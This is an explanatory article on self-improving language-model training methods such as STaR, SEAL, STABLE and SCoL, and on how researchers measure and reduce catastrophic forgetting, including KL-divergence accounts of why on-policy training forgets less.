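# Self-improving AI training systems, catastrophic forgetting and change after deployment

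## What are self-improving training systems, and what is catastrophic forgetting?

In a self-improving training system, a substantial part of what changes an AI model comes from the model's own outputs or from altered copies of it. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a model trains on something new. These were separate subjects for a long time. Researchers have worked on forgetting in neural networks since 1989, while self-training of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) has developed mostly since 2022. The subjects overlap in any model that keeps updating itself, because each update can overwrite earlier abilities.

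### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers inside that function are its weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of weights, and what a model has learned is spread across many of them, so the same weights help answer questions about chemistry and French grammar. To train a model, a program runs an example through it, calculates how far the output falls short (the "loss"), calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then on smaller and more selective material.

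Developers mainly use two methods in the later stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example texts, usually prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs instead of copying a set answer. A procedure scores these outputs, for example by running a program the model wrote to see whether it passes its tests, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

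RL researchers call the model a "policy", meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. This is the origin of the term "on-policy data", which is important in work on forgetting and means data produced by the current version of the model. All other data are off-policy, including textbook solutions, a stronger model's answers, and the model's own answers from several updates ago.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation"), instead. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes an original table W and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction to it has only about 65,500 numbers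 to train, or 0.4% as many. Because the original weights don't change, removing the adapter restores the old model. But while the adapter is in place, the model computes with the corrected weights, so it can lose abilities just as a fully retrained model can.

### What the model supplies

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a technical overview of the field, defines self-improvement as learning in which a model repeatedly raises its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The loop must run without people labelling data or correcting errors, and each round must build on earlier ones. An external checker or even a stronger teacher model may take part, provided that the loop is automatic.

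The systems differ in what the model contributes. It can be training data, revised answers or judgments, or variants of the model's own parameters.

Two methods from 2022 set the pattern for models that generate their own training data. In STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, the model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues, doesn't require known answers. Starting from 175 seed tasks, GPT-3 wrote new instructions and responded to them, and filtering the results left more than 52,000 instructions. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on this material raised GPT-3's score on a collection of language tasks by 33 percentage points. In SEAL, a later method, the model learns what kind of training text to write for itself.

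Other systems have the model improve or grade answers. In SELF, a method from 2024, the model drafts a response, criticises it and rewrites it. The rewrite goes into the training set only if it passes a quality check. SynPO keeps both versions and trains the model towards the rewrite and away from the draft. In other methods, the model ranks several of its own answers and then trains on the ranking. A weakness of self-grading is that the model trains on its own misjudgments in the next round.

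In evolution strategies, the training program makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, scores the copies on a task, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. It uses the copies' answers only for scoring and doesn't train the model to reproduce them.

For methods that train on generated outputs, Yang and colleagues describe one cycle as three operations in a row:

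θₜ₊₁ = O(θₜ, R(G(θₜ, D)))

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t rounds, and D is the seed material, which may be prompts, prompts with answers, or nothing. G generates candidate outputs, R judges them, and O updates the weights. The type of update depends on the type of judgment. If R passes or fails each output, O uses supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that passed. If R gives numerical scores, O uses reinforcement learning. If R ranks the outputs, O uses a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

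Self-Instruct does not use this loop. It generated its data once, from a fixed model, and then trained once. Yang and colleagues call this "direct optimization" and consider it stable and computationally efficient, but say the fixed dataset limits improvement. In STaR, the updated model generates the next round's data, so the training data changes as the model does.

By 2026, researchers were trying to extend self-improvement beyond fine-tuning to the rest of model building. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Zitong Yang's 2026 Stanford dissertation, has a model generate synthetic text to improve its own pretraining, and then uses AI to search for better training algorithms.

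Much of what people call self-improving AI doesn't change the model's weights. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, can change how it behaves by saving notes on past tasks, acquiring a new tool, or rewriting the program code around the model. Because the weights stay the same, catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense cannot occur, and an engineer can undo the change by deleting the note or restoring the code. The system can still get worse. For example, a wrong note may mislead it on every later task where it retrieves that note.

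### Forgetting in neural networks

McCloskey and Cohen named the problem in 1989. They trained a small neural network on 17 sums involving the number one (1+1, 9+1 and so on) until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, French (1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero after 15.

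People also forget when they learn similar material, but much more slowly. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. They forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of that experiment on a network and saw the same abrupt collapse as with the sums. This contrast with human memory led them to the word "catastrophic". Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found that networks meant to model how people recognise things they have studied rapidly forgot well-learned items. He also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or fluctuated.

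*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Hinton and colleagues discussed interference between tasks in 1986. They guessed that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The changes do not cancel out, because training reduces the loss on the new task and nothing keeps the weights where the old task needs them. The same network can learn both tasks if the training program mixes their examples together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. French traces the problem to the network's single set of shared weights, which makes it useful by letting it generalise to new cases but also lets new learning disturb old learning.

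There are three classic remedies for catastrophic forgetting. Replay mixes old data, or a substitute for it, into the new training data, so the loss includes errors on both. Penalty methods estimate how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalize changes to the important ones. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) tested on handwritten digits and Atari games in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The third remedy uses separate parameters, giving each new task its own part of the network, or its own network, and leaving the old parts unchanged.

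Each of these methods has drawbacks. Replay requires training on old material repeatedly, although van de Ven and colleagues cite evidence that fairly small amounts can be enough. Penalty methods depend on judging which weights matter, which is very hard to do well in a deep network. Using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, but it works only when the current task is known, and learning one task doesn't help with the others. The underlying problem is the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which methods that preserve old knowledge often make it harder to learn anything new. Companies tend to avoid the problem by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, which is very expensive.

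### How researchers measure forgetting

The usual approach is to train a model on several tasks in turn and test it on all of them along the way. Suppose there are three tasks, each scored out of 100.

| | When learned | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Task 2 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| Task 3 | 90 | 90 | not counted |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the end scores, (60 + 80 + 90) / 3 = 76.7. Average forgetting is the mean drop on the earlier tasks, (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points. Average forgetting excludes Task 3 because the model had no further training after learning it.

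Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, set out the general formula. Write a(l, j) for the accuracy on task j after training up to task l. After k tasks, forgetting on an earlier task j is the best score the model has had on it so far minus the present one:

f(j) = max over l < k of a(l, j) − a(k, j)

Average forgetting is the mean of f(j) over the k − 1 earlier tasks. Using the best past score matters when accuracy on a task rises before it falls. In one example, accuracy on the first of four tasks runs 70, 80, 60, 50 as training proceeds. Forgetting measured from the peak is 30 points. An older measure, which starts from the score when the model first learned the task, gives 20 because it leaves out the 10 points the model gained on the first task by learning the second.

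Neither average accuracy nor average forgetting is enough alone. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model scoring 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average accuracy as a model with the scores reversed, though the first has overwritten the old task and the second has failed to learn the new one. A model that never changes shows no forgetting, even though it learns nothing new. For this reason Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure called intransigence, the gap between the model's score on a new task and that of a reference model trained on all the data at once. Average accuracy and average forgetting remain standard, and *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025) reports both.

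Forgetting is hard to measure in language models because there is no clear list of tasks to test. A general knowledge benchmark covers thousands of unrelated facts, and a model can lose a hundred of them and learn a hundred others with no change in its total score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question before and after a stage of training. It counts changes from right to wrong as forgetting and, separately, changes from wrong to right as gains. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions would appear to show 25% forgetting, although neither had any knowledge to lose, so the paper subtracts the share of changes that guessing alone would produce.

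They applied this to almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, on 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what much of the earlier literature had led them to expect. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved performance in mathematics. One mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, was an exception, with substantial forgetting in many categories. These results come from training pipelines that developers had already tuned and released, so they are weaker evidence about experimental methods that update a model repeatedly.

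It is also unclear exactly what such tests detect. The correction for lucky guesses assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, but a model with partial knowledge may do neither. Harmon and colleagues caution that a newly wrong answer may mean the model has trouble retrieving knowledge that is still in its weights. The same question arose with early networks. French reports that when Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn material it seemed to have lost, it often relearned very quickly. Later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

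### Why the two subjects meet

Van de Ven and colleagues define continual learning as learning step by step from a stream of data whose character changes over time. A self-training loop inherently produces such a stream because each updated model writes different data from the one before, so every round risks forgetting. A half-point drop on an old skill is hard to tell from noise in a single test, but twenty such drops could add up to ten points. The reward adds to the problem, because a loop that scores only mathematics answers does not penalize the model for losing its French. Nobody will notice that loss unless someone tests for it.

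The usual remedy for forgetting is to retrain from scratch on all the data, which doesn't suit a system meant to update often and with little compute. Repeated self-training can also cause other damage, such as model collapse, in which a model's outputs lose variety and accuracy. On the other hand, a model was already fairly likely to produce its own newly generated outputs, so training on them may shift its probabilities less (researchers usually measure the shift as KL divergence) than training on text from another source would. How much a self-improving model forgets depends heavily on where its training data come from and how it updates its weights.

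## How does a model write its own training data, and what does it then forget?

Developers normally teach a language model a new document by training it on the document's text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model first rewrites the document as study material and then trains on what it wrote. They compare this to a student who revises from notes instead of the textbook. They call the text the model writes a self-edit. It can also contain training settings, such as how large each weight change should be. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to teach the model which self-edits work.

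### From a passage to an update

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages that come with questions and answers. Each passage goes through four steps:

1. The program shows the model the passage and prompts it for a list of implications, which may be inferences or plain restatements.
2. The program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the implications.
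3. The updated model answers about five questions on the passage without seeing it.
4. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, marks the answers against the reference answers. The share it marks correct is the self-edit's score.

If θ is the model's weights and SE the self-edit, then step 2 is θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), and step 3 tests θ′.

Here is an invented passage: "The engineer Ilse Maren built the Varn Point lighthouse in 1871, after two ships sank on the reef below. Its lamp burned whale oil until 1904, when the harbour board switched it to electricity." The model might write this self-edit:

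- Ilse Maren was the engineer behind the Varn Point lighthouse.
- Ships had sunk near Varn Point before 1871.
- The Varn Point lamp burned whale oil for 33 years.
- The Varn Point lighthouse has had an electric lamp since 1904.

One question might be what the lamp burned in 1890. The passage doesn't mention that year, but the third line makes the answer easier to work out.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes five self-edits for each passage. The program trains a separate adapter on each one and repeats this with three random seeds to even out luck. With five questions, each self-edit therefore gets 15 answers. The results might look like this:

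| Self-edit | Content | Correct out of 15 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close copy of the passage | 5 | 0 |
| B | Two implications about the ships | 6 | 0 |
| C | Five short facts | 9 | 0 |
| D | Ten short facts, each naming the lighthouse | 11 | 1 |
| E | Ten short facts, one of them wrong | 8 | 0 |

The program then discards all the trial adapters, goes back to the original weights θ, and trains the model to write self-edit D when it sees this passage. The facts about the lighthouse are lost with the adapters, but the model keeps a tendency to write notes like D. To make it remember the lighthouse, a developer would have the trained model write one more self-edit and would then keep the resulting update.

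SEAL therefore has two nested loops. The inner loop turns one self-edit into one weight update. The outer loop uses the scores of those updates to change how the model writes self-edits.

### The reward and the training rule

In its general form, the reward is binary:

r = 1 if training on the self-edit improves the model's score, and 0 otherwise

The passage experiment used a stricter version of the reward, in which only the best of the five self-edits gets a 1. The outer loop then follows ReST-EM, an existing method that samples several outputs, drops those with zero reward, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest.

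This still counts as reinforcement learning. For a passage C, the usual estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights is proportional to

Σ r · ∇ log p(SE | C)

where ∇ log p(SE | C) is the direction that makes a self-edit more likely. When r is 0 the term vanishes, and when r is 1 it is the same term that supervised fine-tuning would use.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, but dropped them because training was "unstable". They don't explain why it was unstable. They do note that how useful a self-edit is depends on the weights it will update. A list of ten facts about a lighthouse, for example, is useful only to a model that hasn't already learned them. Scores from an earlier version of the model can therefore be out of date, so SEAL always generates and scores self-edits with the current version.

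### How well SEAL learns new material

Zweiger and colleagues tested the trained model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one test they updated a fresh copy of the model for each passage, and in the other they trained a single copy on all 200 passages together. These are the preprint's figures for the share of questions answered correctly without the passage:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
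|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model could already answer about a third of the questions before training, and training on the passage alone added less than one point. Adding implications that the model wrote itself raised the score by another 6.2 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by a further 7.3.

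SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's data is less certain. In the one-passage test, the lead is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which could easily be chance. The lead is larger with 200 passages, but a web summary, SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), lists 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data in that test, which would put GPT-4.1 ahead. Those numbers may come from a later revision of the paper.

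The wording of the prompt also mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. Before any reinforcement learning, Zweiger and colleagues told the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, and it scored 49.4%, higher than SEAL's main result. Reinforcement learning then raised that score to 55.6%. Across the five prompts they tried, two rounds of reinforcement learning added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

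A second experiment used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote self-edits that consisted of training settings instead of prose. It chose which altered copies of the examples to train on, the size of the weight changes, and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. But the test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the best hand-chosen settings. The result shows that the model learned to choose good settings for puzzles it could solve, but it is only weak evidence about ARC as a whole.

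Training SEAL takes a lot of compute because it has to fine-tune and test a whole model for each reward, whereas many reward procedures need only one run of a scoring model or a simple check of the answer. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. One round used 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three seeds, for a total of 750 trial updates, and took about six hours on two H100 processors.

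SEAL also needs ready-made questions and answers for every training passage, which most new documents don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. But if the model misread the passage, the same mistake could end up in both the self-edit and the test.

### What happens to earlier passages

Each model in those two passage tests went through only one round of training, so the tests could not measure forgetting from one update to the next. Zweiger and colleagues therefore ran a third test in which one model learned eight passages in sequence. After each update, they retested it on every passage it had already learned. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated, though the model went through several updates without collapsing completely.

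The reward did nothing to prevent forgetting, because it depends only on questions about the current passage. Two self-edits that teach that passage equally well score the same, even if one makes the model forget the previous passage. Zweiger and colleagues say they didn't optimize for retention and offer the test as a baseline. The test is also narrow, with eight edits and questions only about passages in the sequence.

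The model writes a self-edit with the passage in its context, then learns to produce the same sentences without the passage. Those sentences may then be quite improbable for the model, as text by another writer would be. Training on improbable text tends to change a model more, which may explain why its own writing disturbs it this much.

A longer sequence produced a much worse result. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, ran SEAL's procedure on 100 SQuAD passages in a row, using the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. By the end, the model answered only 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages. It had answered 28.2% before any updates, so the updates had also erased most of what it already knew about these subjects. It also learned poorly, averaging only 13.7% on each passage immediately after training on it.

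This result comes from another team's rerun of SEAL as a baseline for a competing method. Their settings seem to have suited the task poorly, since even training on all 100 passages at once left their model slightly below its starting score. The exact figure may therefore understate SEAL's performance. Still, 100 edits is far more than eight, and a gradual decline over eight gives little reason to expect that a model would still work after 100.

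The SEAL team says in *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, that it plans to work on forgetting and that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off".

### STABLE: a limit on each update

One remedy is to check the effects of self-edits without changing the edits themselves. In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) added a gate to SEAL's code. Before merging a new adapter into the model, the program measures how much the adapter harms performance on "anchor" questions, which come from passages the model has already learned. It accepts the update when the measured harm f is within the forgetting budget ε (f ≤ ε).

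If the update exceeds the budget, the program searches for the largest factor α, between 0.1 and 1, by which it can multiply the weight changes and keep the accuracy loss within the budget. Suppose the budget is a seven-point loss and the full update lowers accuracy by 12 points. If the update lowers accuracy by seven points at 60% of its size, the program merges it at 60%. If even a tenth of the update lowers accuracy too much, the program rejects it, and the model doesn't learn the new passage.

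Hoy and Celik tried three ways to measure harm:

- **Exact match** is the drop in the share of anchor questions answered correctly. Another language model does the marking.
- **Added bits** is the model's loss of confidence in its own answers. A model that gives each word-piece of its answer a probability p spends −log₂ p bits on it, and the gate compares the averages before and after the update. A rise of 0.08 bits means that the probabilities have fallen to about 95% of what they were, since 2^−0.08 ≈ 0.95.
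- **KL divergence** is how far the updated model's word probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The program estimates it on text that the updated model generates.

Only exact match checks whether the answers are right. A model that became confidently wrong would pass the added-bits gate, and a model that only changed its phrasing, harmlessly, could fail the KL gate.

They tested each measure with a looser and a stricter budget, again on Qwen2.5-7B and SQuAD-style passages. For each budget they did 12 runs of eight passages and compared the final model with the original on all eight. The gate has nothing to check at the first passage, so it checked seven updates per run, or 84 per budget. The accuracies below are averages over the eight passages.

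| Gate | Budget | Original model | After eight updates | Change in points | Updates accepted / shrunk / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 10% | 33.7% | 37.8% | +4.1 | 51 / 33 / 0 |
| Exact match | 7% | 33.5% | 38.5% | +5.0 | 43 / 41 / 0 |
| Added bits | 0.08 | 32.2% | 34.9% | +2.7 | 34 / 50 / 0 |
| Added bits | 0.06 | 33.3% | 35.1% | +1.8 | 23 / 59 / 2 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 | 32.6% | 34.5% | +1.9 | 60 / 15 / 9 |
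| KL divergence | 0.5 | 32.0% | 29.5% | −2.5 | 42 / 25 / 17 |

Hoy and Celik describe the best result as a 40% cumulative improvement. That figure is the sum of the gains on eight passages, which average five points each.

The last row shows most clearly that the gate reduces new learning. Under the strict KL budget, the gate rejected 17 of 84 updates and shrank another 25, and the final model knew less about the eight passages than the original did. Tighter budgets also gave smaller gains with the added-bits gate. Exact match was slightly higher with the stricter budget, but the standard errors on single passages range from about five to ten points, so the small differences between rows may be noise.

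Hoy and Celik conclude that gating reduces forgetting. Their tables show that a gated model can end up somewhat ahead of an untouched one after eight updates, but they don't include SEAL without a gate. An ungated model might have done better or worse on the same passages, so the tables can't show how much the gate contributed.

The budget also limits each update separately, so the changes can add up. Under the KL budget of 0.7 bits, the final model was 1.56 bits from the original. The exact-match models drifted almost as far and answered more questions correctly, which suggests that distance from the original is a poor guide to accuracy in this setting.

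A gate can limit the damage from an update, but it doesn't refresh old knowledge. Replay refreshes it by training the model on old material again. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting and that language models can generate the old material themselves.

### Rewarding the model for what it keeps

Zweiger and colleagues suggested another remedy, a reward that penalizes losses on earlier tasks. Not all later work adopted it. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model designs its own templates for self-edits, but the reward is still for learning the new material, because each template's score is based on the change in question accuracy after its updates.

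Wang and colleagues did include retention in their method, SCoL. A frozen copy of a SEAL-trained model writes the training text, and their model chooses which layers to update. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with its own weights. For each passage, the model writes a list of up to ten layers, and the program attaches LoRA adapters only to those.

The reward for a list of layers is

r = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop on earlier passages

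The drop on an earlier passage is the model's accuracy right after learning it minus its accuracy now, and λ sets how much the drops reduce the reward. Suppose λ is 1. One list of layers gives 60% accuracy on the new passage but lowers accuracy on the earlier ones by an average of 20 points, so its reward is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Another gives only 50% on the new passage but causes no drop, so its reward is higher, at 0.5. Under SEAL's reward, the first list would have scored higher.

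In training, the model writes ten lists for each passage. The program tries them all, keeps the best update, and moves on to the next passage with the changed model. After 50 passages, the program returns to the starting weights and trains them to make the lists that scored well more likely. The model is therefore trained to write lists after earlier updates have changed it, as it will have to in use. After training, the model writes one list per passage, and the program applies it without a check. This method needs the old questions only during training, whereas STABLE needs them at every update.

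After 100 new passages, the results were as follows:

| Method | Right after each passage | Earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | no updates to forget |
| SEAL | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty (λ = 0) | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL with the penalty (λ = 1) | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty raised retention by almost six points and did not reduce new learning. But most of the improvement over SEAL came from updating fewer layers. A fixed rule that always updates the last ten layers, without reinforcement learning, retained nearly as much as the full method. Compared with that rule, the learned choice of layers improved uptake of new passages by 6.6 points.

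Even the best of these models correctly answered only 20.5% of the questions on earlier passages, compared with 28.2% before it had learned any passages. Someone who wanted answers about all 100 passages would have done better with the original model.

SCoL also has a version that doesn't need questions. Its reward measures how much more probable the model finds the new text, minus a penalty if earlier texts become less probable. Wang and colleagues tested this version on LongBench v2, a set of long documents with difficult questions, by feeding the model each document in pieces and then asking the question with the document removed. On 20 documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens (word-pieces), SCoL scored 37.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on one piece after another scored 23.0%, below the 29.5% of a model that had never seen the document. Training on the whole document at once scored highest, at 41.5%.

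Twenty documents is a small sample, but the order fits the older research on forgetting. Training on everything together requires having all the material in advance, which a system that learns during use doesn't have. SCoL doesn't need the material in advance, but it takes a lot of computing because it must adapt and test a copy of the model for every list it tries. Wang and colleagues also warn that with longer training the model may end up using the same few layers for every passage, which would be little more than a fixed rule.

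## Why can training on a model's own outputs reduce forgetting?

In the SEAL experiments, a model trained on text it had written still forgot earlier passages. In several other experiments, though, models trained on their own answers forgot much less than models trained on answers from other sources. The usual explanation is that a model already gives its own answers fairly high probability, so training on them changes it less, as measured by KL divergence.

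### KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The logarithm is positive for outputs that are more probable under P than under Q, and negative for outputs that are less probable. The formula averages these values, weighting each output by its probability under P. The average is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

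Swapping P and Q changes the result because the average is weighted by P. KL(new‖base) is large when the new model often gives answers that were improbable under the base model (the model before training). KL(base‖new) is large when the new model has almost stopped giving answers that the base model gave often. Papers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but they also use these words for comparisons with a target distribution, so writing out both names is safer.

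Suppose a base model gives one of three answers to a question. Answer A is wrong, and answers B and C are right. One developer lets the model generate answers and reinforces the right ones, which raises the probabilities of B and C in proportion to how often the model already gave them. Another developer trains the model to imitate an expert who always answers C.

| Answer | Base model | After reinforcing its own correct answers | After imitating the expert |
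|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B (right) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C (right) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Both new models score 100%, but they lie at different distances from the base model:

Own answers: KL(new‖base) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

Expert: KL(new‖base) = 1 · ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats

A model that always answers correctly must be at least −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats from the base model. The base model gave right answers only half the time, so the other half of its probability has to move onto right answers. The expert's choice adds another 1.61 nats because it also eliminates B, which was already correct.

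KL(base‖new) is infinite for both new models, because each gives zero probability to an answer that the base model gave half the time. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero. If each new model instead gives 1% to every answer listed as zero in the table, and its other probabilities are scaled down to make the total 100%, KL(base‖new) is 1.61 nats for the first and 3.20 for the second, so the order stays the same.

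### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this is why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can in a simulator. For supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers from two larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting in the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, and in the robot model on its old task of opening and closing drawers.

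Because forgetting depends heavily on training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

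They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. This required far more runs than was practical with language models, so they used a small three-layer network. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer, so many different distributions were equally good, as in the example above. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. With about 500 runs per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each candidate quantity and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

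| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, KL(base‖new) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it on prompts from the new task, without old data. The distance the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly, which is relevant to the dispute over parameter drift under evolution strategies.

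Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the smaller KL. It uses the model's current outputs, and it can push the model away from wrong answers. To separate these, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Method | Answers come from | Trains away from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No |
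| SFT | An external source | No |
| SimPO | An external source | Yes |

GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another, while 1–0 Reinforce trains only on the current model's correct answers. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. The two methods that used the current model's answers reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence, so the advantage came from the on-policy data rather than the negative examples. Like SEAL's outer loop, 1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised fine-tuning on fresh, filtered samples, so "RL versus SFT" is a slightly misleading way to put the question.

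The paper's theorem concerns KL(new‖base), although its experiments mostly report KL(base‖new). For rewards of 0 or 1, it shows that repeated sampling and reweighting converges to whichever perfect policy has the smallest KL(new‖base), provided that the set of available policies meets a geometric condition. Neural networks generally don't meet that condition, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem describes a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. None of their main language-model runs included a KL penalty, so the low KL was a by-product of on-policy training.

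### Retaining by Doing

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different route, starting from an apparent contradiction. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target‖model), where the target is the ideal set of answers. This penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the target, so it should encourage the model to cover everything. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model‖target), which lets a model concentrate on one part of the target and neglect others. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting.

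A test of the idea used bell curves on a number line. The target had an "old" curve centred at −3, which represented existing knowledge, and a "new" curve centred at 3.5, which represented the task to learn. When the model was a single curve that started near the old one, it had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, supervised fine-tuning had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve, and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. Supervised fine-tuning therefore forgot slightly less in this case, which matched the textbook expectation.

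Chen and colleagues then gave the model two curves, one near the old target and a spare one at 0.5. Reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new target and left the old curve mostly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old target. It trained only on samples from the new target, which raised the probability there, and since probabilities must add up to one, some of that increase came from the old curve. They argue that a language model is more like the model with two curves, because it already produces many kinds of output.

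*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) works out the limit of this process in a similar two-curve model. In that model, supervised fine-tuning on new data alone eventually drives the weight of the old curve to zero. If a share λ of the training data is old, the old curve keeps a weight of exactly λ. The paper's reinforcement learning objective disturbs the old curve very little, but its target also includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as on the direction of KL. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning on new data alone therefore comes from including the old behaviour in its target.

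In the simulation, even on-policy reinforcement learning caused forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the spare curve. Training can easily reinforce an answer the model sometimes gives, but learning a task far outside its present abilities requires a larger change to the model.

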